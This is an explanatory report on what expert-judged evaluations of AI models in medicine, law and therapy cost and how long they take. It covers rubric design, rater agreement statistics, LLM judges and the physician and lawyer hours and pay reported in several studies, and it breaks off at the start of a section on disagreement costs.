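# The cost and turnaround of expert-judged AI evaluations compared with model release cycles

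## What an expert-judged evaluation involves and where its time goes

In an expert-judged evaluation, qualified professionals rate an AI model's outputs or write the standard that a person or program uses to rate them. Developers, hospitals and university researchers use these evaluations to test how large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer medical, legal or psychological questions. The professionals charge for their time and fit the work around their patients and clients. Vendors replace their models within months, so by the time a slow evaluation ends, few people may still use the model it tested.

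### Why some outputs have no answer key

Many well-known AI benchmarks are easy to mark. A maths problem has a numerical answer and a program either passes its tests or fails, so a script can check thousands of answers in minutes. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, contrasts such tests with the questions clients bring to lawyers and financial advisers, such as whether to litigate or arbitrate. A legal memo on that question can be bad advice even if every case it cites is real, for instance because it overlooks what a trial would cost the client. Two competent lawyers might also write quite different memos that are both good. A treatment plan is similarly hard to mark when an elderly patient has several illnesses and the textbook drug for one makes another worse.

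A reply to a suicidal user is harder still to evaluate, since there is hardly any fact to look up. A therapist has to judge whether the reply recognized how immediate the danger is, kept the person talking, pointed to help, and avoided saying anything that would make an attempt easier. A script that searched for a crisis-line number would pass a reply that pastes in the number and ends the conversation. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) notes that in medicine, predefined correct answers allow objective comparison but do not fully capture whether an answer suits its context or is useful in practice. Someone with training has to read the answer to judge those qualities.

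### The steps, in order

An expert-judged evaluation starts with deciding what to test and choosing the cases. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* proposes a procedure called QUEST, based on a review of 142 studies. Under QUEST, the team defines the model's purpose, its tasks, the people it affects and the criteria for success before picking cases. The paper suggests at least 130 cases and six raters (the people who score the outputs) for tools that support clinical decisions, and about 100 cases and four raters for medical education. Legal cases also need a jurisdiction. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged the professionals who wrote their questions to hint at the relevant one, partly because this leaves less room for opinion about what a good answer contains.

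The next step is the rubric, a written list of criteria, often with points, that a rater uses to score an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the judgment. A holistic rubric asks for one overall verdict, an analytic one for separate scores on, say, accuracy and clarity, and an atomic one for a series of yes-or-no decisions. A hypothetical atomic rubric for a question about chest pain gives 8 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and subtracts 9 for advising the user to wait until morning. An answer that meets only the ambulance criterion earns 8 of the 11 available points, or 0.73.

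Real rubrics are longer, and several experts work on each one. In *PRBench* a rubric has 10 to 30 criteria with weights from −10 to +10, and the negative weights penalise faults such as citing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. One professional writes the rubric, a second reviews and edits it, software checks that it follows the design rules, and an independent expert marks each criterion "agree" or "disagree". In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote to "keep" or "delete" each candidate criterion. Criteria with fewer than two "keep" votes are dropped, and the rest are merged and reworded based on the experts' comments. All of this work takes expert time but doesn't depend on any particular model's answers.

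The team then recruits and trains raters. Akyürek and colleagues screened their professionals with résumé checks and a qualification test. QUEST describes a hypothetical emergency department that wants to test AI summaries of clinical notes. The department finds four physicians, two nurses and a pharmacist, gives them two hours of training, and has them score ten trial outputs. The raters compare their scores, and the organisers rewrite unclear parts of the guideline before the real rating begins.

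A team may need ethics approval before this point, depending on its material and local rules. *Performance of large language models in postoperative hip fracture rehabilitation counseling* used public questions and no patient data, so it did not need a formal committee review, though its raters still gave written consent. *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior* also relied on expert ratings of chatbot answers, and an institutional review board approved its protocol. A team that plans to use real patient records should expect to wait for a committee.

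Once the raters are ready, someone runs the cases through the model and saves the answers. This is quick, but the record has to be exact, because a product name such as "ChatGPT" covers a series of fixed, dated model versions and each score belongs to only one of them. In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) therefore ask authors to report the model's version and release date, the date and location of each query, and whether each question was entered in a new chat.

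Rating is usually best done blind, so that a rater's opinion of a company, or of AI in general, cannot affect the scores. Hiding the model's name is not quite enough, because models have recognisable habits. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* compared five models on bone stress injuries. Before five specialists saw the answers, the researchers put them all into one format, cut each model's typical opening and closing phrases, and removed the reference lists.

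### Settling disagreements

Raters who score the same output will not always give the same score, and how far they do is called inter-rater agreement. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians label 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal. They choose the same label for 17 traces, so their raw agreement is 85 percent. Luck accounts for some of that. One of them calls 30 percent of the traces abnormal and the other 45 percent, and two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would match 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52 of the time. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

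κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when raters are looking for something rare, as dangerous answers usually are. If two raters each flag two of 100 replies as dangerous, with no overlap, they agree on 96 replies, but their kappa is slightly below zero.

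When agreement is too low, QUEST recommends that a panel discuss the differences, revise the guideline, retrain the raters and repeat the rating until kappa reaches about 0.7. The two obstetricians, at 0.69, would have to repeat the rating. The step is hard to budget for because nobody knows beforehand how many rounds it will take. Even one round can require getting busy people into the same meeting. The clinical raters in *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) knew both the product and the field well, and they still settled their differences in live discussion.

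An analyst then combines the scores, typically by taking the mean or median for each quality rated, and tests whether the differences between models are larger than chance would produce. The team writes up the result and, if it wants outsiders to rely on it, publishes the write-up.

### What a team pays for once and what it pays for again

The steps differ a good deal in what happens to them when a new model arrives.

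| Step | For the first model | For each later model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Full cost | Reuse |
| Writing the rubric | Full cost | Reuse, with occasional updates |
| Recruiting and training raters | Full cost | A refresher, or full cost for new raters |
| Ethics approval, where needed | Full wait | Little or none if the protocol allows for further models |
| Collecting the model's answers | Small cost | Repeat |
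| Blinded rating by experts | Full cost | Repeat in full |
| Settling disagreements | Full cost | Repeat |
| Analysis | Full cost | Rerun the same scripts |
| Publication | Full wait | Repeat |

A team can reuse cases and rubrics when the model changes because they describe the problem, which stays the same. But a human rating applies only to the text that was rated. The next model will write a different text, and a physician's 4 out of 5 for the old one is not a reliable measure of its quality.

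An evaluation can't always be reused. QUEST's planning advice is meant to be applied to each use case separately, so a hospital that wants one model both to summarise notes and to answer patients' questions needs two sets of goals, criteria and cases. Published cases can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well from memory. Akyürek and colleagues keep a set of questions private to check for this. Medicine and law also change, so a qualified person has to reread old rubrics occasionally.

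The repeated cost of human grading makes LLM judges attractive. An LLM judge is a large language model that scores the outputs of models in place of a human rater. In the chest-pain example, a program would send the judge the user's question, the model's answer and the single criterion "tells the user to call an ambulance", and the judge would return "met" or "not met". *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused criteria that physicians had written for HealthBench, an earlier medical benchmark, to evaluate Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. GPT-4.1 was the judge and received a separate request for each of 41,180 criteria across 3,474 summaries.

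An evaluation still counts as expert-judged if experts wrote the standard, even if no expert read the answers as part of the scoring. Automating the scoring doesn't remove the experts' work at the start. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a staged procedure for testing models that give dental-hygiene advice. The procedure is designed for reuse with other models and in other fields, but two of its stages need domain experts and are hard to automate, including the one that creates metrics and rubrics for a new field.

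### Counting the hours

For human rating, the basic arithmetic is short:

rating hours = responses × raters per response × minutes per rating / 60

A "rating" here is one person's complete judgment of one response, however many criteria it covers. In an example with invented figures, three different raters judge each of 500 responses from one model, and each rating takes ten minutes. The 1,500 ratings take 250 hours and, at $150 an hour, cost $37,500. If ten raters can each spare five hours a week, they finish in five weeks.

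The cost depends on the total number of hours, and the turnaround also depends on how many hours the raters can work each week. Using twenty raters instead of ten would halve the five weeks but not change the $37,500 cost, apart from the extra training. Using two raters per response instead of three would cut both the time and the cost by a third, but there would be no third opinion when the two disagree.

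Comparing several models multiplies the number of responses experts must judge. For *Four general‐purpose large language models*, researchers put 20 questions about knee replacement to four models and had three surgeons rate all 80 answers blind. That made 240 ratings, each covering 13 qualities, for a total of 3,120 scores. If each rating took ten minutes, the surgeons would have needed 40 hours in total, and a fifth model would have added another ten.

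The formula covers only the time spent rating. Suppose the ten raters in the invented example also sit through two hours of training and score ten trial outputs each, as the staff in the hypothetical emergency department do. This adds nearly 37 hours and $5,500. If the three raters assigned to each response disagree seriously on 100 of the 500 responses and discuss each of those for five minutes, that adds another 25 hours and $3,750. The total is then $46,750, about a quarter more than the formula gave, and it still excludes the cost of the rubric.

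### Three durations

The time an evaluation took can mean any of three things. Rating time is the hours raters spend reading and scoring, 250 in the example. Study turnaround is the calendar time from deciding to evaluate a model to having a usable result. Time to publication is the calendar time from that same decision until outsiders can read the result.

The hours spent rating account for little of the turnaround. Each of the ten raters does 25 hours of rating, which would take less than a week full-time but is spread over five weeks because they have other jobs. If preparing the cases and rubric takes four weeks, recruitment and training two, and adjudication and analysis another two, the whole evaluation would take thirteen weeks. Evaluating the next model would take seven weeks, five of them for rating, because the cases, rubric and trained panel would already be in place.

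Journal publication can add months to an evaluation. The review by Yang, Ko and Woo, which rated no models itself, took 127 days from submission to publication in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. The journal received the manuscript on 14 April 2026, asked for revisions on 12 May, received the revised version on 6 August, accepted it the next day and published it on 19 August. If the thirteen-week evaluation took as long to get through a journal, it would be published about 31 weeks after the decision to run it, not counting the time needed to write the paper. A hospital that ran the test for its own use could act on the result in week thirteen.

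## Hours and pay reported by medical evaluations

Few teams that ask physicians to evaluate AI models publish how much they paid or how many hours the work took. Three papers from 2026 give enough detail to calculate a cost per case, which ranges from about 25 cents to about $72. The dollar amounts below for Japan and Bangladesh assume round rates of 150 yen and 120 taka to the dollar.

### Eighty cases for Japan

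*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. The team adapted part of HealthBench, the benchmark with physician-written criteria, for use in Japan. Many criteria depend on a particular country's health system, so translation alone was not enough. In a chest-pain case from Brazil, for example, one criterion gave 9 points for telling the user to call the Brazilian emergency numbers. The team collected 54 answers to the Japanese translation of this case, three from each of 18 models. None earned the 9 points, although 48 included advice to dial 119, the right number in Japan. All 48 earned the points once the team changed the criterion to 119.

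GPT-5.5 first translated the cases, then used web search to draft Japanese versions of the conversations and criteria, citing its sources. Five specialist physicians each reviewed the drafts for 10 to 20 cases. For each criterion, they could keep the plain translation, accept the draft, rewrite it or delete it, and they could also change the points. They accepted the draft for 80.7 percent of the criteria and rewrote 4.4 percent from scratch.

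Two other physicians then reviewed each case without knowing which criteria came from the model and which from the specialist. They also judged, in the same sitting, whether one saved answer from a commercial model met each criterion. The authors, some of them physicians, settled the disagreements. They dropped one case that asked for an English-to-French translation, leaving 79 cases and 1,022 criteria.

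The budget allowed 30 minutes per case for the specialist and 15 for each of the two reviewers, or about 80 physician-hours in total. The team paid about 860,000 yen ($5,700) for this work, roughly 11,000 yen per case. These are planned hours, and the actual time may have been longer. With about 13 criteria per case, a reviewer had just over a minute to check the wording of each criterion and grade an answer against it. The 80 hours exclude the authors' final review and the trial cases they used to write the physicians' instructions.

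One of the eight physicians was a co-author and the other seven were paid contractors. Dividing the bill by all 80 hours gives 10,750 yen ($72) an hour. If the co-author did an eighth of the work unpaid, the contractors earned about 12,300 yen an hour.

The specialists read every case in full. Sending them only the cases that needed changes would have been cheaper, but GPT-5.5 could not reliably identify those cases. Its estimate of how much work each case's criteria needed matched the specialist's in only 33 of 79 cases. Two physicians agreed with each other only slightly more often, in 43 of 80.

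Reviewers spent some of their time repairing the original rubric. They flagged 67 items, and about a third of the problems came from HealthBench itself. In a case about a breastfeeding mother on an antidepressant, one criterion deducted 10 points for suggesting a change to the dosing schedule without first consulting her psychiatrist, while another added 7 for suggesting that she split or skip a dose. Adapting even a ready-made rubric for another country can therefore take an hour of physician time per case.

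### What the automated grader did

The physicians graded one answer per case, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that the team ran on its own server, graded everything else. It made 110,808 separate "met" or "not met" judgments about the 18 models' 6,156 answers to the translated and adapted versions. All the grading used in the analysis took about 24 hours of processing on one graphics card.

Fees for commercial models came to $60: about $16 for answers from the models under test, $29 for a second grader as a cross-check, and $15 for a trial of possible graders. If two physicians had instead graded one answer per case from each of the 18 models, at 15 minutes an answer, they would have needed 711 hours. At the same hourly rate, this would have cost 7.6 million yen, about nine times what the team spent on physicians.

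Hisada and colleagues used the physicians' grades to choose the grader. They tested nine setups against 997 judgments that the physicians had made and the team had settled. Qwen scored 0.851 on balanced F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and has a maximum of 1, and its Cohen's kappa was 0.70. Two physicians compared with each other scored 0.756, with a kappa of 0.51.

This comparison favors the grader, which was scored against settled judgments, while each physician was scored against one colleague's unsettled opinion. Against the settled judgments, the two reviewers scored 0.858 and 0.898, both slightly above the grader. That comparison favors the reviewers, because the settled judgments came largely from their own grades. The grader was probably about as good as one physician at applying these criteria.

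The automated part was also fast. The team collected the commercial models' answers on 14 October 2026 and graded them two days later. The paper gives no dates for the physicians' work, so it shows the cost of that work but not its turnaround time.

### Two cheaper panels

Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *BANTMEDQA*, paid doctors by the piece to write and rate answers to health questions from public Facebook groups in Bangladesh. The questions were in Bangla script, English or Bangla typed with Roman letters. Ten general practitioners wrote reference answers to 2,000 of these questions for 20 taka (17 cents) each. An answer averaged 32 words and took two to three minutes. Two other doctors then each marked every answer as acceptable or not, at 5 taka (4 cents) and about a minute per rating. At these rates, the answers and ratings cost 60,000 taka ($500) and took about 150 hours.

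The team also avoided paying for discussion by discarding any answer that either rater rejected. It discarded 196 of the 2,000 answers, which wasted about 5,900 taka (less than $50).

Doctors earned the same 5 taka for each AI answer they rated. Two of them scored answers to a sample of 600 questions on a five-step scale from completely incorrect to completely correct, and the team averaged their scores. Having two doctors rate a new model on all 600 questions would cost 6,000 taka ($50) and take a combined 20 hours of their time if each rating again took a minute.

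These ratings took little work, because the models were told to reply in two to five short sentences and the doctors had a reference answer to compare each reply with. The doctors still caught problems that an LLM judge, GPT-4.1 Mini, seems to have missed. On the questions in Bangla script, the judge gave all eight models higher marks than the doctors did. For example, GPT-5-Mini got 80 percent from the judge and 58 percent from the doctors.

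The organisers gave the doctors two months to write the reference answers. The writing took about 83 hours in total, or a little over eight hours per doctor, which is roughly an hour a week if spread evenly. The doctors may have finished early.

In the third account, *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Xunfei Healthcare Technology hired ten licensed physicians with at least five years of practice. For each case, a physician read a medical question and two answers, checked both answers against a rubric and decided which was better. The answer with fewer safety violations won. Medical content, and then extras such as empathy, counted only if the two answers tied on safety.

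A case took about 30 minutes and paid $4, or $8 an hour. Two physicians worked independently on each case, and a third, more senior one decided when they disagreed. For the benchmark's 795 cases, that comes to 795 hours and $6,360 before any tie-breaks if each of the two physicians received $4 per case, or $3,180 if the $4 covered both. The company also paid experts to check the rubrics for its training data, but the paper gives no figure for this.

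| Evaluation | Physicians' work on each case | Cases | Hours | Total pay | Cost per case | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hisada and colleagues | Adapt about 13 criteria; two reviews, each with one answer graded | 80 | 80 (planned) | 860,000 yen ($5,700) | $72 | Not given |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Write one short answer; two ratings of it | 2,000 | About 150 | 60,000 taka ($500) | $0.25 | Two-month deadline for writing |
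| Geng and colleagues | Two physicians each compare two answers using a rubric | 795 | About 795 | $6,360 | $8 | Not given |

The hours and totals in the last two rows are the per-piece rates multiplied by the number of cases. The last row assumes $4 for each physician.

### Why the cost per case differs so much

A case in the Japanese project cost almost 290 times as much as one in the Bangladeshi project because it took more physician time at a higher hourly rate. Each Japanese case took 60 minutes, about 13 times as long as the roughly four and a half minutes for a Bangladeshi case. The Japanese rate was $72 an hour, more than 21 times the $3.33 that the Bangladeshi doctors averaged over writing and rating.

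The projects by Hisada and colleagues and by Geng and colleagues each used an hour of physician time per case, so the whole difference in cost per case comes from pay. Seniority explains some of that difference at most, because although seven of the eight physicians in the Japanese project were board-certified specialists, the ten at Xunfei were experienced too. The country probably matters more. The Xunfei panel included specialists in traditional Chinese medicine, so at least some of its members probably worked in China, where the going rate may be much lower than in Japan.

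Unpaid work can make a project look cheaper than it was. If three surgeons rate answers for a paper they co-author, the project pays them nothing, but the hospital still loses those hours. Another team repeating the study without offering authorship would have to pay them. Hours are therefore a better guide than money to what an evaluation requires, and they are easier to compare between countries.

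### Official wages and the $500 hour

Ahmed and colleagues compare their rates with an official wage. Once Bangladesh's 2026 pay scale is fully in force, a physician entering government service will earn about 60,000 taka a month including allowances, or 346 taka an hour for a 40-hour week. Writing answers paid 400 to 600 taka an hour, which is 16 to 73 percent more. Doctors who rated the AI models earned about 300 taka an hour, which is 13 percent less than the government wage.

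Geng and colleagues compare their pay with market rates for text annotation, which often needs no medical training, so describing it as well above those rates doesn't show that $8 is a good rate for a physician. An official salary is also an imperfect comparison. A doctor deciding whether to spend an evening rating chatbot answers may compare the fee with what they could earn at a private clinic in the same time, which could be much more than the hourly equivalent of a salary.

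At the other extreme, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) write in *Metric Match* that labelling by expert oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour. They cite an earlier publication for the number and use it to explain why expert labels are scarce. They didn't pay this rate themselves, since their experiments used datasets that people had already labelled. The figure is an upper limit, and they give no typical rate.

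The $500 hourly rate is about seven times the Japanese rate and more than sixty times the rate at Xunfei. At $500 an hour, the 80 hours in Japan would have cost $40,000. That rate is a reasonable upper limit for a scarce specialty, but a budget that uses it for a panel of general physicians will probably be several times too high.

Unell and colleagues also use a cost model to estimate that choosing carefully which outputs experts label could save up to $1,041.67 on one medical dataset. Nobody has recorded an actual saving of this kind.

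### What the unpublished costs would change

Three papers are a small sample, and probably not a typical one. Departments whose own staff do the rating have no fee to report, so the average published fee overstates what many evaluations cost in cash.

Other gaps in reporting lower the average. A company that pays top specialists may not want its competitors to know how much. A team that runs out of money or loses its raters halfway may never publish, and such evaluations are likely to be the ones that went furthest over budget. Three papers are too few to show which of these effects is larger.

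The direction of the error is clearer for hours, and the published figures are probably too low. They are either planned times or rough averages per item, and they leave out the time spent recruiting physicians, answering their questions and chasing late work. Researchers do most of this work, and their time is not billed to the evaluation.

### Re-rating one new model

Once experts have done their part, testing another model can be quick and cost almost nothing. For example, to build *LLMEval-Fair*, a benchmark of Chinese university exam questions, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) had more than 30 graduate students screen the questions, with two people checking each one, leaving 78,009. They then used an LLM to turn these into more than 220,000.

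Each new model answers 1,000 questions from this bank at least three times, and GPT-4o marks the answers. Zhang and colleagues have tested nearly 60 models this way over 30 months, typically within a week of release. GPT-4o's marks agreed with those of human experts with a kappa of 0.907. But GPT-4o is given the correct answer when it marks, so its task is closer to marking an exam than to judging a medical consultation.

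The estimate below is for physicians who rate the new model's answers themselves. It uses 130 cases, QUEST's minimum for tools that support clinical decisions. It assumes that the cases, rubric and panel already exist and that two physicians rate every answer.

Fifteen minutes per answer is a reasonable middle value. The reviewers in Japan had 15 minutes, which included checking the criteria, and the physicians at Xunfei took 30 minutes for two answers. The Japanese reviewers differed on about a quarter of their judgments, so the estimate includes time for a third physician to resolve disagreements on a quarter of the criteria.

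Two physicians: 130 × 2 × 15 / 60 = 65 hours

Third physician: 130 × 0.25 × 15 / 60 = 8 hours

Total: 73 hours

| Estimate | Pay per hour | Where the rate comes from | Cost of 73 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $8 | Paid by Geng and colleagues | $584 |
| Middle | $72 | Paid by Hisada and colleagues | $5,256 |
| High | $500 | Upper limit cited by Unell and colleagues | $36,500 |

The middle figure is the best starting point for a hospital or university in a rich country, because it is based on what a team paid a panel of mostly specialists. The high figure would apply if every rater were an oncologist paid at the top of the range, which few evaluations need. All three figures exclude refresher training and the organisers' time.

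The cost depends as much on the minutes per answer as on the pay. If each answer took half an hour, the middle estimate would double to about $10,500. For very short answers, the cost can fall far below the low estimate. At one minute per rating and the Bangladeshi rate of 5 taka, two ratings of all 130 answers would cost about $11.

An LLM judge costs even less. Grading 130 answers on 13 criteria each takes 1,690 judgments. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the second grader in the Japanese project, cost $0.00084 per judgment, so using it to grade the new model would cost about $1.40.

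For a team that can afford the middle estimate, physicians' time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Split among ten physicians, 73 hours is a little over seven hours each. They would finish in about a week and a half at five hours a week each, but would need more than seven weeks at one hour a week, the pace implied by the Bangladeshi deadline.

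## Hours and pay reported by legal and therapy evaluations

Before rating an AI answer, a lawyer has to spend time looking up the cases it cites. Therapists disagree so much about what a good answer is that a reliable score can take several times as many raters.

The law costs below are estimates based on the median wage of US lawyers, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics put at $151,160 a year for May 2024, or about $73 an hour. That is close to the $72 an hour that Hisada and colleagues paid physicians in Japan, but it is a salary, and law firms bill clients several times as much for the same hour.

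### Grading 808 legal answers by hand

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested AI research tools sold to lawyers. These tools search a legal database and pass the results to a language model, a method their vendors promoted as a way to avoid made-up law. The team put 202 questions to LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research) and, for comparison, GPT-4. They took 40 of the questions from existing sets and wrote or adapted the other 162.

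Three labelers with legal expertise split the 808 answers between them and graded each as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. An answer counted as hallucinated if it misstated the law or cited a source that didn't support what it said. Westlaw's tool hallucinated in a third of its answers, and the other two legal tools did so in more than a sixth.

A fourth labeler then graded 48 of the answers again, using only the written instructions, and chose the same label for 85.4 percent of them (a kappa of 0.77). This agreement check added 6 percent to the number of gradings, whereas having three people grade every answer would have tripled it.

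If each of the 856 gradings took 15 minutes, which is a guess, they would have taken 214 hours in total and cost about $15,600. At ten minutes each the cost would be about $10,400, and at half an hour about $31,200. A refusal takes seconds to grade, but a long answer that cites several cases could take more than half an hour. The estimate excludes writing the questions and later rechecking every answer marked as hallucinated.

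Akyürek and colleagues put their experts' time into rubrics instead. *PRBench* has more than 1,100 tasks in law and finance and over 19,000 criteria, or about 17 per task. The physicians in Japan had just under five minutes to adapt and check each criterion. At that pace, 19,000 criteria would take about 1,500 hours and cost about $110,000 at the lawyers' wage. Both estimates are probably too low, because the physicians started from a model's drafts. The cost estimate also assumes that finance professionals earn what lawyers do.

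If lawyers instead graded 1,100 answers from one model by hand, at 15 minutes each, the work would take 275 hours and cost about $20,000. The reusable rubrics would therefore pay for themselves by the sixth model, provided an LLM judge can apply them well enough.

### Why a legal answer takes so long to check

Many of the errors that Magesh and colleagues found involved real cases. In response to a question about fraudulent loans, Westlaw's tool said that a lender who receives the collateral has received part of the loan money back, and it attributed this rule to the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*. The court held the opposite, but a rater who only confirmed that the case existed would have passed the answer.

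Westlaw's tool sometimes stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases, so a rater had to work out where the rule came from and then find that a later court had rejected it. Legal training helps raters catch other errors, such as one answer's claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which a lawyer would know is impossible.

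Longer answers contain more to check, so a wordier tool is more expensive to test. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

Seventy of the 202 questions dealt with disagreements between US appeals courts, overturned precedents or recent changes in the law. One asked whether employers in the Sixth Circuit, a federal court region that covers Ohio and three other states, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. An answer based on valid precedents from another region could be wrong there.

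A team that tests a tool for use in ten states therefore needs raters who know the law of all ten or have time to look it up. Adapting a health benchmark for Japan took about an hour of physician time per case, and a legal benchmark might need something similar for each new state. Court rulings also make old answer keys wrong. One question was about when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases, but the Supreme Court had abandoned that standard in 2022.

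Testers also need the vendor's permission to use the product. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests from the Stanford team for access to Westlaw's AI tool and agreed only after the team had released its first results. The team ran its questions on the other three systems between 22 March and 22 April 2024. It ran them on Westlaw's tool in five days, from 23 to 27 May, even though someone had to paste each question into a chat window. By then LexisNexis had released a second version of Lexis+ AI, and the results may not apply to it.

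Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, also relies on vendors' cooperation for its Vals Legal AI Reports. LexisNexis withdrew its tool from the first report, which came out in February 2025. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part in the October 2025 report on legal research, which compared four AI products and a group of lawyers on about 200 questions. Grading the roughly 1,000 answers once, at 15 minutes each, would take 250 hours and cost an estimated $18,000. More money wouldn't solve the access problem, because a vendor that expects a poor score can stay out, and buyers then learn nothing about its product.

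### The bill for one therapy benchmark

*Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) reports the costs of a therapy evaluation in detail. It examines whether chatbots take over thinking that users should do for themselves. On its scale, a reply that hands a distressed person a list of solutions is riskier than one that helps the person reflect. The benchmark, Cognitive Atrophy Bench, uses real counseling conversations and replies from five models.

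| Phase | Hours | Cost | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write the manual and calibrate | 40 | $2,500 | $62.50 |
| Reviewer training and workshops | 15 | $1,500 | $100 |
| Main rating phase | 163 | $6,528 | $40 |
| Total | 218 | $10,528 | $48 |

The team spent $500 on access to commercial models, less than a twentieth of what it spent on people. It ran the open models on shared research computers and did not report the cost.

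Three clinical experts wrote the scoring scheme, and graduate students in clinical psychology applied it, so the $40 an hour is a rate for trainees. Licensed therapists would probably charge more. The $100 for training is harder to explain, but the 15 hours may count workshop sessions attended by several paid people.

In the main phase, the reviewers covered 820 client messages with five replies each. The recorded hours work out to 12 minutes per message, in which a reviewer read all five replies, entered 80 scores and highlighted the passages that justified them. That is nine seconds per score, which is very fast, so the recorded hours may be incomplete. The team counted 4,924 judgments of the 4,100 replies, which suggests that most replies had only one reviewer.

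Those 4,100 replies were about a tenth of the 42,230 in the benchmark. Rating all 42,230 at the same pace would have taken about 1,680 hours and cost about $67,000. Testing one more model on the same 820 messages would take about 33 hours and cost about $1,300.

Seven reviewers trained in two rounds. They scored a trial set, discussed their disagreements in a workshop and then scored a second set. Six reviewers' agreement with the experts rose by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh's fell from 69.9 to 69.0 percent, and the team excluded that reviewer from the main phase. A team that needs six reviewers should probably recruit and train more than six.

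After the second round, the remaining reviewers matched the experts on 78.8 percent of scores. That figure is somewhat generous because the team counted certain neighboring scores as matches on six of the 20 attributes. The average kappa was 0.65 for scores of the clients' messages and 0.67 for the replies. Following the QUEST procedure, which sets a threshold of about 0.7, would have required a third round. Clinicians who rated transcripts for *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk mental health conversations, also went through rubric training and calibration.

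### One hundred professionals with 20 answers each

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave each expert a much smaller share of the work in *CounselBench*. They hired 100 mental health professionals through the freelance platform Upwork and asked each to rate 20 answers to questions from a public counseling forum. The answers came from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and human therapists, and the raters didn't know the source of each answer. Five people rated each of the 400 answers, for a total of 2,000 ratings.

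The median rater took 82 minutes, or about four minutes per answer, and also wrote several hundred words of explanation. All the raters together took perhaps 180 hours. The total would be 137 hours if everyone had taken the median time, but a quarter took more than three hours. Some of the slowest may have left the survey open during a break. At the $40 an hour that Badawi and colleagues paid, 180 hours would cost about $7,200.

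Before the evaluation began, the organizers ran three pilot rounds with eight participants and checked each rater's credentials by license number, professional profile or work history. They also limited the test to three models, partly to avoid tiring the raters.

Using 100 people kept each person's workload small, but the project still took a long time. According to USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?*, the study began in 2024. The team posted its paper in June 2025 and published it at a 2026 conference. When the team ran follow-up experiments on LLM judges, two models it had used earlier, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were no longer available.

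Li and colleagues found high agreement among raters. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with any number of raters, ranged from 0.72 for toxicity to 0.83 for empathy. The choice of raters still affected the scores. On answers rated by every experience group, raters with one to three years of experience gave an average of 3.58 out of 5 for empathy, and those with more than ten years gave 2.97. Scores from the groups in between don't follow a clear trend, so experience may not be the cause. Still, a team that hires juniors to save money can't assume that senior clinicians would give the same scores.

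For the second part of the study, ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions meant to provoke particular faults, such as recommending a specific medication. Five others judged 1,080 replies from nine models. They only had to say whether each reply had the targeted fault, a much smaller task than scoring six qualities and explaining the scores.

### Three psychiatrists who disagreed

The three senior, certified psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) agreed far less with one another. After a 90-minute calibration session, each scored the same 360 replies on eight factors, from the severity of potential harm to empathy, without knowing which model had written each reply. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 had written the replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders.

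If each answer took four minutes, as in *CounselBench*, this would have taken each psychiatrist about 25 hours. The panel's 75 hours would cost an estimated $5,400 at the Japanese physicians' rate, and probably more for psychiatrists in the United States. Calibration and the interviews that followed would add roughly seven hours.

The team measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies rather than from the raters. For a single psychiatrist, the ICC ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.295 for "active listening", and it was 0.269 for all factors pooled. Under common guidelines, anything below 0.40 is poor. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.147 overall, far below the figures in *CounselBench*.

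Part of the gap between the two studies may come from the answers being rated. These reliability measures compare the disagreement between raters with the spread between answers. The spread was wide in *CounselBench*, where the human therapists averaged 2.60 out of 5 overall and Llama averaged 4.29. When all the answers are fairly good, they are harder to tell apart, and even small differences in raters' taste lower the reliability.

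The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies where mistakes could do the most damage, those that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on ADHD. The difference was modest, with scores deviating from their average by 0.60 points on the five-point scale for the suicide-related replies and 0.46 for the ADHD ones.

### How disagreement multiplies the cost

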